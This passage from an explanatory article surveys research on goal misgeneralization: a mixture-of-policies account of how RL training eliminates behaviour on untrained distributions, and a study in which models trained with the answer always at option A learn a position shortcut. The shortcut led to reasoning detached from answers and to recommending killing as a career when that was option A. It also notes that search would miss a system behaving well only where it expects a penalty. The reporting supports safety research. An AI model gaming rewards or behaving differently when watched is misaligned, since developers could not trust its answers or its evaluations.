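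Minimax regret doesn't require anyone to know the proxy goal, which is an advantage over varying the coin by hand. But the level generator must be able to produce situations in which the proxy and intended goals call for different behavior, and the reward in those situations must be correct. When the training mix contained no such situations, the agents failed unless the editing could create some. Correct rewards may be harder to provide for a language model, given how often Zhang and colleagues' judges disagreed about the kind of conflict an adversary would look for. Such a search also wouldn't expose a system that behaves well wherever it expects a penalty.

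### More training on the same tasks

If nobody can supply the revealing situations, a developer might hope that more training on the existing tasks would still help. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show how it can do the opposite. They treat a language model as a weighted mixture of policies, each of which may behave differently on different kinds of prompt:

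π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + …

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and the weights w add up to 1. The idea is that reinforcement learning mainly changes the weights and leaves the policies as they are. Let each weight be proportional to exp(ηᵢ), where ηᵢ is an adjustable number. If policy i earns an average reward of rᵢ in training and the whole mixture earns R, gradient training changes ηᵢ at the rate

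wᵢ(rᵢ − R)

A policy's η rises if it earns more than the mixture's average and falls if it earns less. The factor wᵢ makes η change faster for a policy with a large weight. Because the weights must add up to 1, a policy whose η is rising can still lose weight if another policy's η rises faster.

Suppose a clerk starts as a mixture of three policies and trains only on assignments in which the charter's top-ranked crew is also the cheapest. The average reward is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the three η's change at rates of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and 0.3 × (−0.7) = −0.21. The last column shows the result of following the equation further.

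| Policy | Reward in training | Starting weight | Later weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Pick the cheapest crew | 1 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Pick the wrong crew | 0 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

Training has nearly eliminated the incompetent policy. It has also turned the charter policy's modest lead over the price policy into a large one, although the two earn the same reward. If their starting weights had been exchanged, the clerk would have ended up picking the cheapest crew just as reliably. Barzdukas and colleagues prove both effects in general: every inferior policy's weight goes to zero, and among equally rewarded policies with different starting weights, the heavier one's relative lead keeps growing. Under a different algorithm, natural gradient descent, the relative lead stays constant, so the first two weights would end at about 0.71 and 0.29. With either algorithm,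 more training on the same assignments does not help the policy that started behind catch up.

The researchers built a mixture of two policies into Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, for their main demonstration. The tasks were the same multiple-choice science questions under two labels, "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B". One policy, Alice, answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and the other, Bob, does the reverse. Each policy's responses begin with its name, so the researchers could see which one the model was using. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of examples from both, the model used each about half the time.

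They then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions with label A only. Averaged over five seeds, accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A, close to the original model's 0.65, but fell from 0.40 to zero under label B. The model now answered as Alice almost every time, although the reward did not depend on the name. It still knew the science, since it could answer the same questions under label A. Training on label B instead reversed the pattern.

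The effect doesn't depend on the model's size or on artificial labels. In the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, accuracy rose from 46 to 92 percent under the trained label and fell from 44 percent to zero under the other. In a version of the experiment without labels, one policy answered science questions and the other questions about reading passages. Rewarding only answers to the reading questions raised accuracy on them from 17 to 34 percent and reduced accuracy on the science questions from 37 percent to zero.

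A version of the experiment with dated questions shows which policy wins when two earn the same reward. The fine-tuning examples came from three policies, which answered questions labelled up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused all later ones. These policies made up 80, 15 and 5 percent of the examples. The researchers then trained the model on 2025 questions, for which the second and third policies earn the same reward. As the theory predicts, the second policy, which had started with the larger share, came to account for 81 percent of answers. Training on 2026 questions then selected the third policy, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. A developer who kept retraining on the previous year's tasks would have fixed each failure only after it appeared.

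The researchers built in all these failures. Every policy in the dated version refused 2027 questions, so training had no better policy to select, and the original Gemma model had no habit of refusing questions because of a label. Barzdukas and colleagues call their results existence proofs. The results show that a model's scores on the trained tasks can rise while it fails completely on equivalent ones, but they provide no evidence about how often ordinary training produces such a mixture. The researchers also had difficulty removing several of the simplifications at once.

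### When the right answer is always option A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) planted a shortcut in the training data rather than a policy in the model. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train ten models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights, on questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn rewards by solving the problems or by always choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

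Many of the smaller models learned the shortcut. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99 percent of the time and got 26 percent of the questions right, about the same as guessing. After the same training with shuffled options, it got 67 percent right. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82 to 31 percent, but the larger Qwen models kept most of theirs. Different models therefore learned different rules from the same feedback, and size alone didn't determine which rule a model learned.

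The training may have made the models unusually likely to learn the shortcut. In the first stage, they had to answer with just a letter and no written working, so solving the problem was much harder than choosing A. Until the last stage, they did not write out their reasoning before answering.

Some models could still do the mathematics. In one example, a model correctly worked out that one box of juice costs 2 dollars more than another, which was option D, but then answered A. Mishra and colleagues measured how often correct reasoning came with a wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, the rate was 66 percent when a language model judged the reasoning, but 19 percent when a program compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct one. The two figures differ too much for either to be precise, but both rates were low or near zero after training with shuffled options.

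The habit also spread to a question about values. Mishra and colleagues asked the models to recommend a career, either earning money by killing people (option A) or through honest work (option B). Qwen2.5-1.5B recommended killing in 84 percent of 50 samples, compared with 4 percent before the training. This could have passed for emergent misalignment. But when the researchers swapped the two options, the rate fell to zero, so the model was choosing a position and not a kind of career. The swap is a contrastive test, and without it they could easily have mistaken a superficial habit for a terrible value. (They used only one such question, and most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option.)

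Finally, they trained the affected models for another 200 steps with the options shuffled, which should correct the habit. The results were uneven. In Qwen2.5-3B, the judged rate of correct reasoning with a wrong answer fell from 66 percent to below 1 percent. Qwen2.5-1.5B still recommended killing in 70 percent of samples when that was option A. Two of the three reruns of Llama 3.2-3B still chose A 76 and 72 percent of the time on 50 questions about biology, logic and other subjects, although correct reasoning with a wrong answer had become rare on the mathematics test by the program's count.

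In the coin game, training included moved coins from the start. Here the correction came after the models had learned the habit, and it covered only mathematics. Longer or broader retraining might have removed the rest of the habit. But a developer who checked only mathematics would have had little reason to continue retraining.
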